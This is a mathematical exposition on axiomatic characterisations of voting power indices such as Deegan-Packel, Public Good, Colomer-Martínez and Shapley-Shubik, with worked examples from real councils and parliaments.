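With the three shared axioms, uniqueness follows without induction, because the axiom expresses every game directly in terms of unanimity games. This directness is also a weakness, since the axiom is itself the formula, whereas DP-mergeability is a condition on two games from which a formula for all games follows. The axiom also refers to a game in which voter 1 is a dictator, although voter 1 cannot pass anything alone in the game under study. Someone not already thinking of Johnston's way of sharing credit would have little reason to propose it.

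*Two new power indices based on winning coalitions*, by Alonso-Meijide, Ferreira and colleagues, introduces the remaining two indices, which apply the Deegan-Packel and Public Good formulas to all winning coalitions that contain no null player. Without this restriction, a null player could receive a positive share of power, as the Council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972 shows. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed twelve votes to pass. Luxembourg was a null player but belonged to seven of the fourteen winning coalitions, so counting memberships in all fourteen would give it 1/9 of the power. Counting only the seven coalitions without Luxembourg gives the three large countries 3/14 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5/28 each, and Luxembourg 0.

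The four-voter game has no null player, so all five winning coalitions count. The version with equal shares gives (7/20, 17/60, 11/60, 11/60), and the version with memberships gives (1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 1/5).

Álvarez Mozos states a characterisation of each index by the three shared axioms and a monotonicity axiom. The monotonicity axioms again apply when $M_i(v) \subseteq M_i(w)$, but one scales by the number of null-player-free winning coalitions and the other by the total membership of these coalitions. The theorems are false as stated, since the table shows that each index violates its own monotonicity axiom. No index satisfies either set of axioms. In the game where voter 1 or voter 2 can act alone, the null-player-free winning coalitions are {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. Their number is 3 and their total membership is 4, but the test for scaling factors requires 1 + 1 = 2.

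The proof wrongly assumes that the inclusion $M_i(v) \subseteq M_i(w)$ between sets of minimal winning coalitions implies the same inclusion for the larger sets of winning coalitions that contain $i$ and no null players. In the four-voter game, {1, 2, 3} is such a coalition for voter 2, but it is not one in $u_{\{1,2\}}$ because voter 3 is a null player there.

A natural repair is to compare the null-player-free winning coalitions that contain $i$ instead of the minimal ones. Both indices satisfy the repaired axioms, and with three voters these axioms also determine the index. For example, voter 1 belongs to {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} both under majority rule and in the game with minimal winning coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The first game has four null-player-free winning coalitions and the second has three, so the version with equal shares must assign 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 to voter 1 in the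 second. For larger committees, uniqueness would need a new proof, because deleting the minimal winning coalitions without voter $i$ can turn other voters into null players and so change which coalitions the repaired axiom compares.

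## Replacing symmetry or the null player property

The parallel sets of axioms so far differ in how they relate games to one another or in the total power they allow. One can also replace two axioms they share, symmetry and the null player property. Replacing symmetry gives indices that depend on the voting weights as well as on the winning coalitions. For cooperative games in general, replacing the null player property gives equal division instead of the Shapley value, but this result doesn't carry over directly to voting.

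### Power in proportion to weight

Under symmetry, two voters who must agree get 1/2 each, even if one has 50 votes and the other has one. Armijos-Toro and colleagues replace symmetry with weighted symmetry. In a weighted majority game whose only minimal winning coalition is $S$, the members' numbers must be in the same ratio as their weights:

$$\frac{f_i(q; w)}{f_j(q; w)} = \frac{w_i}{w_j} \quad \text{for all } i, j \in S.$$

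Together with efficiency and the null player property, this gives each member $w_i / w_S$, where $w_S$ is the total weight of $S$.

Weighted symmetry also requires an index to take the quota and the weights as its input, because the winning coalitions alone do not determine the values. The games [4; 2, 2] and [4; 3, 1] have the same winning coalitions, since both voters must agree in each game, but the axiom requires (1/2, 1/2) in the first and (3/4, 1/4) in the second.

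Colomer and Martínez (1995), in *The Paradox of Coalition Trading*, proposed an index of this kind. They were studying parties that trade support across several parliaments, and needed to measure what a party gains from different coalitions. Their index follows Deegan and Packel in making all minimal winning coalitions equally likely, but the members share the prize in proportion to their weights:

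$$CM_i(q; w) = \frac{1}{|M(v)|} \sum_{S \in M_i(v)} \frac{w_i}{w_S}.$$

Armijos-Toro and colleagues add a counterpart to the Public Good index, which they call the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index. It multiplies each voter's number of minimal winning coalitions by the voter's weight:

$$HCM_i(q; w) = \frac{|M_i(v)|\, w_i}{\sum_{j \in N} |M_j(v)|\, w_j}.$$

In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] both indices give (3/5, 1/5, 1/10, 1/10). They coincide whenever all minimal winning coalitions have the same total weight, which here is 5.

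### Merging weighted majority games

Characterising these indices requires a new definition of merging, because the ordinary union of two weighted majority games is not always a weighted majority game. Armijos-Toro and colleagues show this with [13; 8, 6, 5, 1, 0], whose minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and [15; 1, 2, 5, 10, 10], whose minimal winning coalitions are {3, 4}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}. In the union, {1, 2} and {3, 4} win while {1, 4} and {2, 3} lose. As in the four-voter example given earlier, no weights and quota can produce this.

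The new union takes the lowest quota and each voter's highest weight. The result is always a weighted majority game, but it may have winning coalitions that neither original game had. Combining [5; 1, 2, 3] and [6; 1, 4, 5] gives [5; 1, 4, 5], in which {1, 2} wins although it loses in both parts. Armijos-Toro and colleagues therefore call a list of games mergeable only under four conditions:

1. All the games have the same quota.
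2. A voter has the same weight in every game, except that it may be 0 in some.
3. A coalition that loses in all the games also loses in their union.
4. The union has as many minimal winning coalitions as the separate games have in total.

Each index then has its own merging axiom. The index of the union is an average weighted by the number of minimal winning coalitions for the Colomer-Martínez index, and by the total weight of these coalitions for the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index. For example, [4; 3, 2, 0] and [4; 3, 0, 1] merge into [4; 3, 2, 1], and weighted symmetry gives (3/5, 2/5, 0) and (3/4, 0, 1/4) for the first two games. The Colomer-Martínez index averages these with weights of 1/2 each, which gives (27/40, 8/40, 5/40), while the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index uses weights of 5/9 and 4/9, which gives (6/9, 2/9, 1/9).

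Efficiency, the null player property, weighted symmetry and one of these merging axioms characterise the corresponding index. The uniqueness proof splits a game into one part for each minimal winning coalition, then merges all the parts at once. In each part, every voter outside the coalition has weight 0, except null players.

An axiom about merging only two games at a time would not be enough, because it would not determine the index of the game [51; 50, 46, 4, 1]. The minimal winning coalitions of this game are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. If it came from two mergeable games, {2, 3, 4} would have to win in one of them. If voter 1 has weight 50 in that first game, it already has all four coalitions, and the second game can only repeat some of them. If voter 1 has weight 0 in the first game, the other three coalitions must come from the second. Every voter then has full weight in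 the second game, so it also has {2, 3, 4}. Both cases violate the fourth condition.

### Counting parties or counting seats

The four indices form a two-by-two table.

| | Merging by number of minimal winning coalitions | Merging by their total size |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Deegan-Packel | Public Good |
| Weighted symmetry | Colomer-Martínez | Holler-Colomer-Martínez |

In the second column, "size" means number of members for the Public Good index and total weight for the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index, so these two characterisations differ in two axioms.

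Random draws in a parliament, where the voters are parties and the weights are seats, show why. Each index is a party's probability of being selected in a different draw. For the Deegan-Packel index, a minimal winning coalition is drawn and then one of its parties. For the Colomer-Martínez index, a minimal winning coalition is drawn and then one of its seats. For the Public Good index, one entry is drawn from a list of the parties in every minimal winning coalition, with a party repeated for each coalition it belongs to. For the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index, the list contains the parties' seats instead. In the first pair, changing from parties to seats affects only how a coalition's share is divided among its members. In the second pair, it also affects how much each coalition counts, because a coalition with more seats takes up more of the list.

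Making the two changes separately gives two further indices. In [51; 50, 46, 4, 1], the six combinations are as follows.

| Weight of a coalition | Members share equally | Members share by weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deegan-Packel: 0.375, 0.208, 0.208, 0.208 | Colomer-Martínez: 0.607, 0.345, 0.038, 0.010 |
| Number of members | Public Good: 0.333, 0.222, 0.222, 0.222 | No name: 0.539, 0.407, 0.043, 0.011 |
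| Total weight | No name: 0.399, 0.258, 0.175, 0.169 | Holler-Colomer-Martínez: 0.595, 0.365, 0.032, 0.008 |

For example, voter 1's Colomer-Martínez index is the average of 50/96, 50/54, 50/51 and 0, and their Holler-Colomer-Martínez index is 150/252. The unnamed index in the last row assigns equal values to the members of a single minimal winning coalition, but it violates symmetry in this game, where voters 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable but get different values. No index can satisfy both symmetry in every game and merging by total weight.

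### Dependence on the choice of weights

The game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions as [51; 50, 46, 4, 1]. The Shapley-Shubik, Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices are therefore unchanged, but both weight-based indices become (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Voter 2's Colomer-Martínez index, for example, falls from 0.345 to 0.167. With other weights for the same game, voter 1's Colomer-Martínez index can take any value strictly between 3/8 and 5/8. It approaches 3/8 when the four weights are almost equal, and 5/8 when voters 1 and 2 hold nearly all the votes in almost equal parts.

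Every weighted majority game has infinitely many such representations (*Representation-Compatible Power Indices*, 2015). Kurz (2018), in *Which Criteria Qualify Power Indices for Applications*, argues that an index should depend on the game and not on its representation, and his definition of a power index excludes the Colomer-Martínez index.

This objection is decisive when the weights are only a convenient description. The UN Security Council has no official weights, so the values of the two weight-based indices depend on an arbitrary choice of weights and don't measure anything about the Council. With the weights of 7 and 1 given earlier, the permanent members together get 35/39, or about 0.90, under both indices. Weights of 10 and 1 with a quota of 54 describe the same voting rule, but give them 50/54, or about 0.93.

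In a parliament, the weights are real quantities, namely numbers of seats. Armijos-Toro and colleagues give several reasons for using them. The most general is that voters with different weights should naturally have different power, an assumption that the study of voting power began by questioning. In the council with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, any two members can pass a proposal, but the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index is (0.48, 0.37, 0.15). The index equals the voting weights whenever all voters belong to the same number of minimal winning coalitions.

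Interchangeable voters often have different weights. Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021) prove in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* that every committee of three or four voters with all-different weights contains at least two interchangeable voters, whatever the quota. One of their examples is a former association of three French municipalities with 7, 5 and 3 seats, where any two had a majority. Symmetry and proportionality to weight will therefore usually conflict in small committees.

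A second reason concerns small groups that act as a bloc, as in Ecuador's National Assembly. Armijos-Toro and colleagues argue that if the bloc joins a coalition, each group's chance of being decisive should be proportional to its number of members. The argument works if any seat in the bloc may supply the last vote needed, but it works less well for the parties in a minimal winning coalition, which loses its majority if even its smallest party leaves.

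The best reason for letting the Colomer-Martínez index change with the seats is its original purpose. According to Armijos-Toro and colleagues, it arose from the idea of forming a cabinet. Ministries are a prize to divide, and political scientists have long observed that coalition partners tend to receive them roughly in proportion to their seats, a regularity known as Gamson's law. But used this way, the index predicts how parties divide ministries under a particular custom, and two parliaments with the same winning coalitions can divide them differently. The argument doesn't extend to the Holler-Colomer-Martínez index, which Armijos-Toro and colleagues intend for public goods. A public good isn't divided among the parties, and the index instead counts how many legislators belong to the coalitions that provide it.

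Other indices use weights but don't depend on the particular ones a committee has. Kurz mentions some that average over all possible representations of a game. These give interchangeable voters equal values, because any weights that favour one voter have a counterpart that favours the other. They satisfy ordinary symmetry but violate weighted symmetry.

### Null players and nullifying players

A nullifying player makes every coalition they join worthless. Efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player property, which gives null players 0, characterise the Shapley value. *Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007) shows that giving 0 to nullifying players instead of null players characterises the equal division value, which gives every player $v(N)/n$.

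The proof resembles the one for the Shapley value but uses a different basis for the space of games. Let $e_T$ be the game in which coalition $T$ is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Any coalition containing a player outside $T$ is worth 0, so players outside $T$ are nullifying and must get 0. By symmetry and efficiency, the members of $T$ share $e_T(N)$ equally, where $N$ is the set of all players and $e_T(N)$ is 1 if $T = N$ and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of multiples of such games, so by additivity each player gets an equal share of the worth of $N$.

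Neither the nullifying player property nor the proof works for voting. The whole committee wins in every simple game, so no player can be nullifying and every power index satisfies the property. Replacing the null player property with it in Dubey's set is therefore equivalent to deleting the null player property. Both the Shapley-Shubik index and equal division satisfy the remaining axioms, which are efficiency, symmetry and transfer.

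Many other indices satisfy these three axioms. Under transfer, making a coalition $S$ win has the same effect on power whatever the starting game. Symmetry makes this effect equal for all members of $S$ and equal for all outsiders, and efficiency makes the gains and losses cancel. This leaves one free number for each coalition size from 1 to $n-1$. The null player property fixes all of these numbers, but the nullifying player property doesn't fix any of them.

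Suppose the whole committee is allowed to lose, but adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The nullifying player property still adds nothing to efficiency and symmetry, because a nullifying player can exist only when no coalition wins, and the other two axioms already give everyone 0 in that game. The games $e_T$ are voting rules under which a group can pass a proposal only if nobody else supports it, and no committee would adopt such a rule.

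A related comparison does carry over, with an odd result. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null, nullifying, or dummifying players*, consider players whose presence prevents cooperation but leaves everyone what they can achieve alone. If such a dummifying player must get exactly their own individual worth, the same axioms characterise the equal surplus division value:

$$f_i(v) = v(\{i\}) + \frac{v(N) - \sum_{j \in N} v(\{j\})}{n}.$$

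Some simple games have dummifying players. If exactly one voter can pass a proposal alone, that voter is dummifying and must get 1.

With efficiency, symmetry and transfer, this is enough to determine the index in all simple games. Suppose that voter 1 is the only voter who can act alone, and that a coalition $S$ of two or more other voters becomes winning. Voter 1's power is 1 before and after, so the change does not affect voter 1. The same argument applies to every other voter outside $S$, and symmetry and efficiency then rule out an effect on the members of $S$. Therefore, only coalitions of one voter can affect anyone's power.

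The resulting index gives each voter 1/4 in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1]. In a committee of three where either of two voters can pass a motion alone and the third is a null player, it gives the two voters 2/3 each and the null player −1/3. The characterisation closely parallels Dubey's, but the index is unsuitable for measuring voting power.

### Equal treatment of null players

Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, weaken the null player property instead. Suppose that player $i$ is null in both $w$ and $u$, and that these games have the same total worth, $w(N) = u(N)$. Null player neutrality requires that adding either game to a third game $v$ has the same effect on $i$:

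$$f_i(v + w) = f_i(v + u).$$

The player may gain from being in a group that produces more, but how the other players produce it must make no difference. With efficiency, linearity (additivity that also covers multiples of games) and symmetry, this axiom characterises all the mixtures

$$\alpha \cdot \text{equal division} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Shapley value}, \qquad \alpha \in \mathbb{R}.$$

The sum of two simple games is not a simple game, so the axiom needs a translation. All simple games have the same total worth, and a natural version is that every null player in every game gets the same number $c$. By symmetry and efficiency, each of the $s$ members of $S$ then gets

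$$\frac{1 - (n-s)c}{s} = \alpha \cdot \frac1n + (1-\alpha) \cdot \frac1s, \qquad \alpha = nc,$$

in the unanimity game $u_S$. Transfer extends this to the mixtures of equal division with the Shapley-Shubik index. DP-mergeability and PG-mergeability extend it to mixtures with the Deegan-Packel and Public Good indices, because equal division satisfies all three axioms. The null player property sets $\alpha$ to 0 in each case.

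With $\alpha = 1/2$, each of the three small voters on the Nassau County board gets 1/12, and each of the large ones gets 1/4. In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], the half-and-half mixture of equal division and the Shapley-Shubik index is (5/12, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6), which equals the Deegan-Packel index. The two rules give different results whenever a committee has a null player, so agreement in one game is poor evidence that two indices are alike.

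Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object to the null player property on ethical grounds because it would, for instance, justify giving unemployed people no share of national income. This is a serious objection when dividing income, and it might apply to a voting body that distributes money among its members, but it has no force if the index measures influence. Luxembourg was a null player in the early Council of the European Communities, and giving it a positive number would not have compensated it for that. Kurz considers the null player property, symmetry, positivity and efficiency essential in nearly every application.

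*A Public Help Index* (Bertini, Gambarelli and Stach, 2008) nevertheless proposes an index that violates the null player property. It modifies the Public Good index by counting all winning coalitions instead of only the minimal ones. *Reformulation of Public Help Index θ Using Null Player Free Winning Coalitions* (Stach, 2021) rewrites the index to show how much of the power goes to null players. A null player belongs to exactly half of all winning coalitions, and so gets half as much power as a voter with a veto, who belongs to all of them. On the Nassau board, the three null players would get 2/15 each, or 40 per cent of the total. The index doesn't describe who makes decisions, but it could describe who benefits from them, since people may enjoy a public good that they had no part in securing.

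### A monotonicity axiom for equal division

Another characterisation of equal division does apply to simple games. Casajus and Huettner report that van den Brink also used coalitional monotonicity, which resembles Young's strong monotonicity but compares the worth of the coalitions that contain a player instead of the player's contributions to them. For voting, the axiom requires voter $i$ to have at least as much power in $v$ as in $w$ if every coalition containing $i$ that wins in $w$ also wins in $v$.

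Together with efficiency, this axiom makes power independent of the voting rule. Under unanimity, only the whole committee wins. In any other simple game the whole committee still wins, and so do some smaller coalitions, so no voter may have less power than under unanimity. Since the total is always 1, no voter may have more either. Symmetry gives everyone $1/n$ under unanimity, and therefore in every game.

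Without symmetry, voters can have unequal shares, but each voter's share must still be the same under every rule. In *Preserving or removing special players*, Béal, Rémila and Solal (2013) study the cooperative-game counterparts, called weighted division values, which divide the worth of the whole group in fixed proportions.

Young's axiom avoids this result because it is stated in terms of swings. When the committee moves from unanimity to [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], voter 3 belongs to more winning coalitions than before but loses the only swing it had under unanimity, because {1, 2, 4} now wins without it. The Shapley-Shubik index of voter 3 can therefore fall from 1/4 to 1/12 without violating strong monotonicity.

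## What a one-axiom difference proves and what it does not

Let $A$ stand for the three shared axioms. Suppose that $A$ and a fourth axiom $X$ characterise an index $f$, that $A$ and $Y$ characterise $g$ on the same class of games, and that the two indices differ in at least one game. Then $g$ violates $X$ and $f$ violates $Y$. If $g$ satisfied $X$, it would satisfy all four axioms that single out $f$, so it would equal $f$.

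The conclusion about $g$ requires only that $g$ satisfies the shared axioms, so it doesn't depend on $Y$. Dubey's theorem therefore shows that the Johnston index violates transfer, whichever axioms characterise it.

The uniqueness proof also shows where to find a violation. Among the games in which $f$ and $g$ differ, take one with as few minimal winning coalitions as possible, and split it into two games, one with a single one of these coalitions and one with the rest. The indices agree on all the simpler games in the calculation, so $g$ must violate $X$ for this pair. In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1], transfer requires 7/12 for voter 1, but the Deegan-Packel index gives 5/12. The index satisfies transfer for other pairs, such as $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and $u_{\{3,4\}}$, where both transfer and the index give each voter in the union 1/4. The theorem proves that a violation exists, but not how large it is or how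 often it occurs.

### The difference depends on the other axioms

Transfer distinguishes the Shapley-Shubik index from the Deegan-Packel index only relative to the other axioms in a particular list. A different list can separate the same two indices by a different axiom, so transfer is not the only way to characterise their difference.

The original and normalised Banzhaf indices, for example, differ in two axioms in the sets given earlier, since one set has transfer and the Banzhaf total while the other has weighted transfer and efficiency. But most of both sets can be replaced with a single condition, that the voters' index values must be proportional to their numbers of swings. Adding efficiency then gives the normalised index, and adding the Banzhaf total gives the original one, so the two indices differ in one axiom and transfer appears in neither set.

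For the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, the distinguishing axiom can concern total power, the merger of two voters, or the gains and losses when a coalition stops winning. *Power indices and the veil of ignorance* (2002) adds attitudes to risk. It treats an index as the utility of each role in a committee to someone who doesn't yet know which role they will have and who compares lotteries over roles by expected utility. Both indices give 1 to a dictator and 0 to a null player. If three voters must all agree, each has 1/3 under the Shapley-Shubik index and 1/4 under the Banzhaf index. A person with Shapley-Shubik utilities would exchange this role for a lottery between being a dictator and being a null player only if the chance of being a dictator was at least one in three. For a person with Banzhaf utilities, one in four would be enough, so this person puts a lower value on power that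 depends on other people's consent.

All these axioms fix how the weight of a swing in the formula depends on its size. The axioms that distinguish the Deegan-Packel index from the Public Good index, whether they concern merging, scaled monotonicity or new voters, all determine whether a minimal winning coalition counts once or once per member. For each of these two pairs of indices, the different characterisations therefore describe a single difference. The Shapley-Shubik and Deegan-Packel indices are harder to compare in this way, because they also differ in self-duality and in whether gaining a swing can reduce a voter's power.

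Adding an axiom to the list can also make the distinguishing axiom weaker. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* needs transfer only for games without a veto player because taking duals swaps unions and intersections:

$$d_{v \vee w} = d_v \wedge d_w, \qquad d_{v \wedge w} = d_v \vee d_w.$$

If an index is self-dual, the transfer equation for $v$ and $w$ is also the transfer equation for their duals, so self-duality replaces part of the transfer axiom in Dubey's set. The Deegan-Packel index is not self-dual, and the argument at the start of this section no longer shows whether it violates the restricted transfer axiom. In [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], the restricted axiom and the shared axioms together require a value of 7/12 for voter 1, but the Deegan-Packel index gives 1/3, so it violates the restricted axiom too.

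### When an axiom only restates a formula

Being the only index that satisfies four axioms does not by itself make an index good. The earlier index based on squared numbers of swings satisfies the three shared axioms, but nobody has a reason to use it. Suppose the fourth axiom requires voters to have exactly this index's values in every game with two or more minimal winning coalitions. The shared axioms determine the values in unanimity games and the fourth axiom determines them in all other games, so the four axioms characterise the index.

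Testing the axioms for logical independence doesn't reveal the trick. Halving the values in unanimity games violates only efficiency, giving every player $1/n$ in those games violates only the null player property, and giving everything to one member of the coalition violates only symmetry. Any other index that satisfies the shared axioms shows that the fourth axiom is not redundant. The result is a correct characterisation with four independent axioms, parallel to Dubey's, but it provides no support for the index.

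An axiom must meet further conditions to support an index. People should be able to understand it, and see why someone might want it, without knowing the index. It should be weaker than the formula, so that other rules also satisfy it. It should also have consequences in particular cases that people can judge without first calculating the index.

An axiom can leave an index's values in the unanimity games free and still not be weak. With four voters, transfer determines the index in the other 151 of the 166 simple games once its values in the 15 unanimity games are known, but it doesn't restrict those 15 games. The same is true of the two mergeability axioms and of the artificial axiom about squared swings. Transfer and mergeability relate the values in different games, so changing a value in a unanimity game also changes the values in games built from it. For example, the Banzhaf index satisfies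 transfer with different values in the unanimity games, and its values elsewhere differ accordingly. Under the artificial axiom, the values in the other 151 games would stay the same, because the axiom contains the formula for them.

Some of the axioms discussed earlier are easier to judge in the four-voter game than others.

| Axiom | Another rule that satisfies it | What to judge in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1] |
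|---|---|---|
| Transfer, restated | Banzhaf index | Whether allowing {1, 3, 4} to win should affect voter 1 equally from $u_{\{1,2\}}$ and from unanimity |
| DP-mergeability | Equal division | Whether voter 1's power should be halfway between 1/2 and 1/3 |
| Average loss equals average gain | Equal division | Whether voter 2 should gain as much as each member of {1, 3, 4} loses when that coalition stops winning |
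| Banzhaf total | Equal division of the same total | Whether the voters' power should sum to 5/4 |

The condition on average losses and gains is the easiest to judge because it concerns only a few votes. The Banzhaf total is the hardest. DP-mergeability is in between because it is easy to understand but depends on whether the two coalitions are equally likely.

Even a good distinguishing axiom supports an index only together with the other axioms in its set. Comparing parallel sets cannot test the axioms they share, because every index compared satisfies them. Someone who rejects efficiency as a requirement for a measure of influence has no reason to accept either the Shapley-Shubik or the Deegan-Packel index, however persuasive either index's fourth axiom is.

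### More than two levels of approval

A characterisation holds on a stated class of games. The classic proofs reduce each game to games with a single minimal winning coalition, for which the shared axioms determine the index. On another class, this argument may fail because the reduction produces games outside the class, as it can with weighted majority games, or because the shared axioms do not determine the index for the simplest games.

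The shared axioms fail in this way when voters have more than two options. In a game with several levels of approval, each voter chooses one of $j$ levels, the outcome is one of $k$ levels, and more support never lowers the outcome. Ordinary simple games have $j = k = 2$. With $j = 3$ and $k = 2$, voters can vote no, abstain or vote yes, and the proposal passes or fails.

Suppose that a proposal passes only if voter 1 votes yes and voter 2 does not vote no. To extend the Shapley-Shubik index, let the voters declare their votes in random order, with yes, no and abstention equally likely. The pivotal voter is the first whose declaration settles the outcome. Two orders and nine combinations of votes make 18 cases. Voter 1 is pivotal in 12 of them, so the index is (2/3, 1/3).

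Another index considers only the case where everyone abstains. Voter 1's abstention then defeats the proposal in either order, so the result is (1, 0). *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* proves that this index also satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and transfer on the whole class. So does the index that considers only the case where everyone votes yes, which gives (1/2, 1/2). In ordinary yes-no games, considering only unanimous yes votes or only unanimous no votes gives the usual Shapley-Shubik index, so neither produces a different index.

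The shared axioms do not determine this choice. The two voters must give different levels of support, so they are not interchangeable, and neither is a null player. Only efficiency applies, and it allows any division $(x, 1-x)$.

With two voters, abstention and two outcomes, $x$ is the only free number. Once it is fixed, transfer determines the index in every other game. Suppose that voter 2 can now also pass a proposal alone by voting yes. Transfer gives

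$$(x,\,1-x) + (0,\,1) - \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12\right) = \left(x-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac32-x\right).$$

The Shapley-Shubik index has $x = 2/3$ and gives (1/6, 5/6), while the index based on universal abstention has $x = 1$ and gives (1/2, 1/2). Both satisfy all of Dubey's axioms, so those axioms do not determine whether voter 2 has five times as much power as voter 1 or the same amount.

The corresponding set of axioms for the Banzhaf index fails for the same reason. It fixes the total in the first example at 1 but not how that total is divided. Bernardi (2018) reached both conclusions for games with abstention, although its counterexamples need correcting. The counterexample for the Shapley-Shubik index violates efficiency when a proposal passes with everyone abstaining, and the one for the Banzhaf index has the wrong total when two voters must both vote yes.

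### The axiom that restores uniqueness

*Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* replaces transfer with average convexity. This axiom uses the average game $\tilde v$, which measures the strength of each coalition $S$. That strength is the average change in the outcome when the members of $S$ move together from the lowest to the highest level of approval and everyone else's vote stays fixed. The average covers all ways the others can vote and is scaled so that the whole committee has strength 1.

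In the example, voter 1 makes a difference unless voter 2 votes no, so voter 1's strength is 2/3. Voter 2 makes a difference only if voter 1 votes yes, so voter 2's strength is 1/3. A lottery between two simpler rules gives the same strengths, with a 2/3 chance that voter 1's yes alone decides and a 1/3 chance that voter 2's does. Average convexity requires that if two such mixtures of games have the same average game, the same mixtures of index values must also be equal. Efficiency and the null player property give (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the two simpler rules, so

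$$f(v) = \tfrac23(1, 0) + \tfrac13(0, 1) = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac13\right).$$

Average convexity, together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property, characterises the Shapley-Shubik index for any number of levels. It is stronger than transfer, which it implies because the average games of $v$ and $w$ have the same sum as those of their union and intersection. On ordinary simple games it also implies self-duality, because a game and its dual have the same average game.

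People can understand average convexity without knowing about pivotal voters, and it holds for other rules, such as a half-and-half mixture of the Shapley-Shubik index and equal division. But the average treats all levels of approval as equally likely, as the index does. If nobody ever abstained and yes and no were equally likely, each voter in the example would have strength 1/2, and the same calculation would give (1/2, 1/2). Someone who rejects equal probabilities for the three votes therefore has no reason to accept this axiom.

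Bernardi instead keeps Dubey's axioms, except that anonymity replaces symmetry, and adds a fifth for games with only one minimal way to pass a proposal. The fifth axiom specifies how much power a voter loses when the rule changes so that the voter can abstain instead of having to vote yes. If two voters must both vote yes, each has power 1/2. If voter 2 may abstain, the axiom sets voter 2's power to the average of 1/2 and 1/6, which is 1/3. The 1/6 is the probability that the proposal would have passed under the old rule if voter 2 had voted yes, divided by the number of voters whose votes can affect the outcome. Adding this axiom restores uniqueness, but hardly anyone would propose that average without having already calculated the index.

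The problem persists when voters can choose any number between 0 and 1, as they might for a tax rate. Suppose two voters choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the outcome is $x_1 x_2^2$. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* calculates (5/12, 7/12) for the extended Shapley-Shubik index. An index that considers only the case in which everyone chooses 1/2 gives (3/8, 5/8) and satisfies the same four axioms. This refuted Kurz's earlier conjecture that the four axioms are enough to determine the extended index for such decisions. The paper still claims that they are enough when voters have several levels but there are only two outcomes, but the example with abstention contradicts this claim.

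### Coalitions that depend on how the others group

The Deegan-Packel and Public Good characterisations extend more easily to a different class of games, in which whether a coalition wins can depend on how its opponents are grouped. In a plurality contest, for example, a party can win against divided opponents and lose if they unite. A winning coalition in this class is therefore defined by its members and the grouping of the other voters. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues assume that a winning coalition still wins if it grows or if its opponents become more divided. A minimal winning coalition then has as few members as possible and faces opponents who are as united as possible.

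With this definition, the formulas and all four axioms in each set still apply. The sets with mergeability axioms still uniquely characterise the two indices, as do the sets with monotonicity axioms. The shared axioms again determine the index values for games with one minimal winning coalition, and merging such games never produces a game outside the class.

The null player property is more demanding on the larger class of games, however. Suppose that voter 1 wins alone if voters 2 and 3 are separate, but nobody wins if they unite against voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 belong to no minimal winning coalition, so both must get 0, although together they can prevent voter 1 from winning. In ordinary simple games, a voter who belongs to no minimal winning coalition can never affect the result, so an argument for the property there does not automatically support it on the larger class.

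Alonso-Meijide and colleagues apply the indices to the Andalusian parliament of 2015. From largest to smallest, its five parties were the Socialists (PSOE), the conservative PP, the left-wing Podemos, the liberal Ciudadanos and the left-wing IU. After long negotiations, the Socialist candidate became regional president with the votes of PSOE and Ciudadanos. Most decisions require a majority, but Alonso-Meijide and colleagues argue that plurality better models the choice of a president, because a minority government can take office if its opponents don't agree on an alternative.

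Under the plurality rule, the group with the most seats wins. If PP, Ciudadanos and IU form a group and Podemos stands alone, the three-party group and PSOE tie at 47 seats each. The three parties win the tie because they received more votes in the election than PSOE did (1,707,083 to 1,409,042). The rule has nine minimal winning coalitions.

| Winning coalition | How the other parties group |
|---|---|
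| PSOE | PP; Podemos, Ciudadanos and IU |
| PSOE | PP and IU; Podemos and Ciudadanos |
| PSOE | PP and Ciudadanos; Podemos and IU |
| PSOE and Ciudadanos | PP, Podemos and IU |
| PSOE and Podemos | PP, Ciudadanos and IU |
| PSOE and IU | PP and Podemos; Ciudadanos |
| PP and Podemos | PSOE; Ciudadanos and IU |
| PP, Podemos and Ciudadanos | PSOE and IU |
| PP, Ciudadanos and IU | PSOE; Podemos |

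PSOE appears alone three times and with one partner three times, so its Deegan-Packel index is (3 + 3/2)/9 = 1/2. It has six of the 17 memberships, which makes its Public Good index 6/17.

| Party | Seats | Deegan-Packel, majority | Deegan-Packel, plurality | Public Good, majority | Public Good, plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSOE | 47 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.353 |
| PP | 33 | 0.208 | 0.130 | 0.222 | 0.176 |
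| Podemos | 15 | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.222 | 0.176 |
| Ciudadanos | 9 | 0.208 | 0.130 | 0.222 | 0.176 |
| IU | 5 | 0 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.118 |

Under both indices, plurality benefits the largest and smallest parties at the expense of the other three. The size of PSOE's gain differs between the indices because three of its minimal winning coalitions have only one member. The Deegan-Packel index gives PSOE a full share for each of these coalitions, while the Public Good index gives them less weight than larger coalitions.

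The shared axioms also determine less under plurality than under majority rule, where they leave only one number free. Under plurality there are no null players or interchangeable parties, so only efficiency constrains the values, and it leaves four numbers free. The fourth axiom therefore has much more influence on the result under plurality, although the axiom sets are the same.

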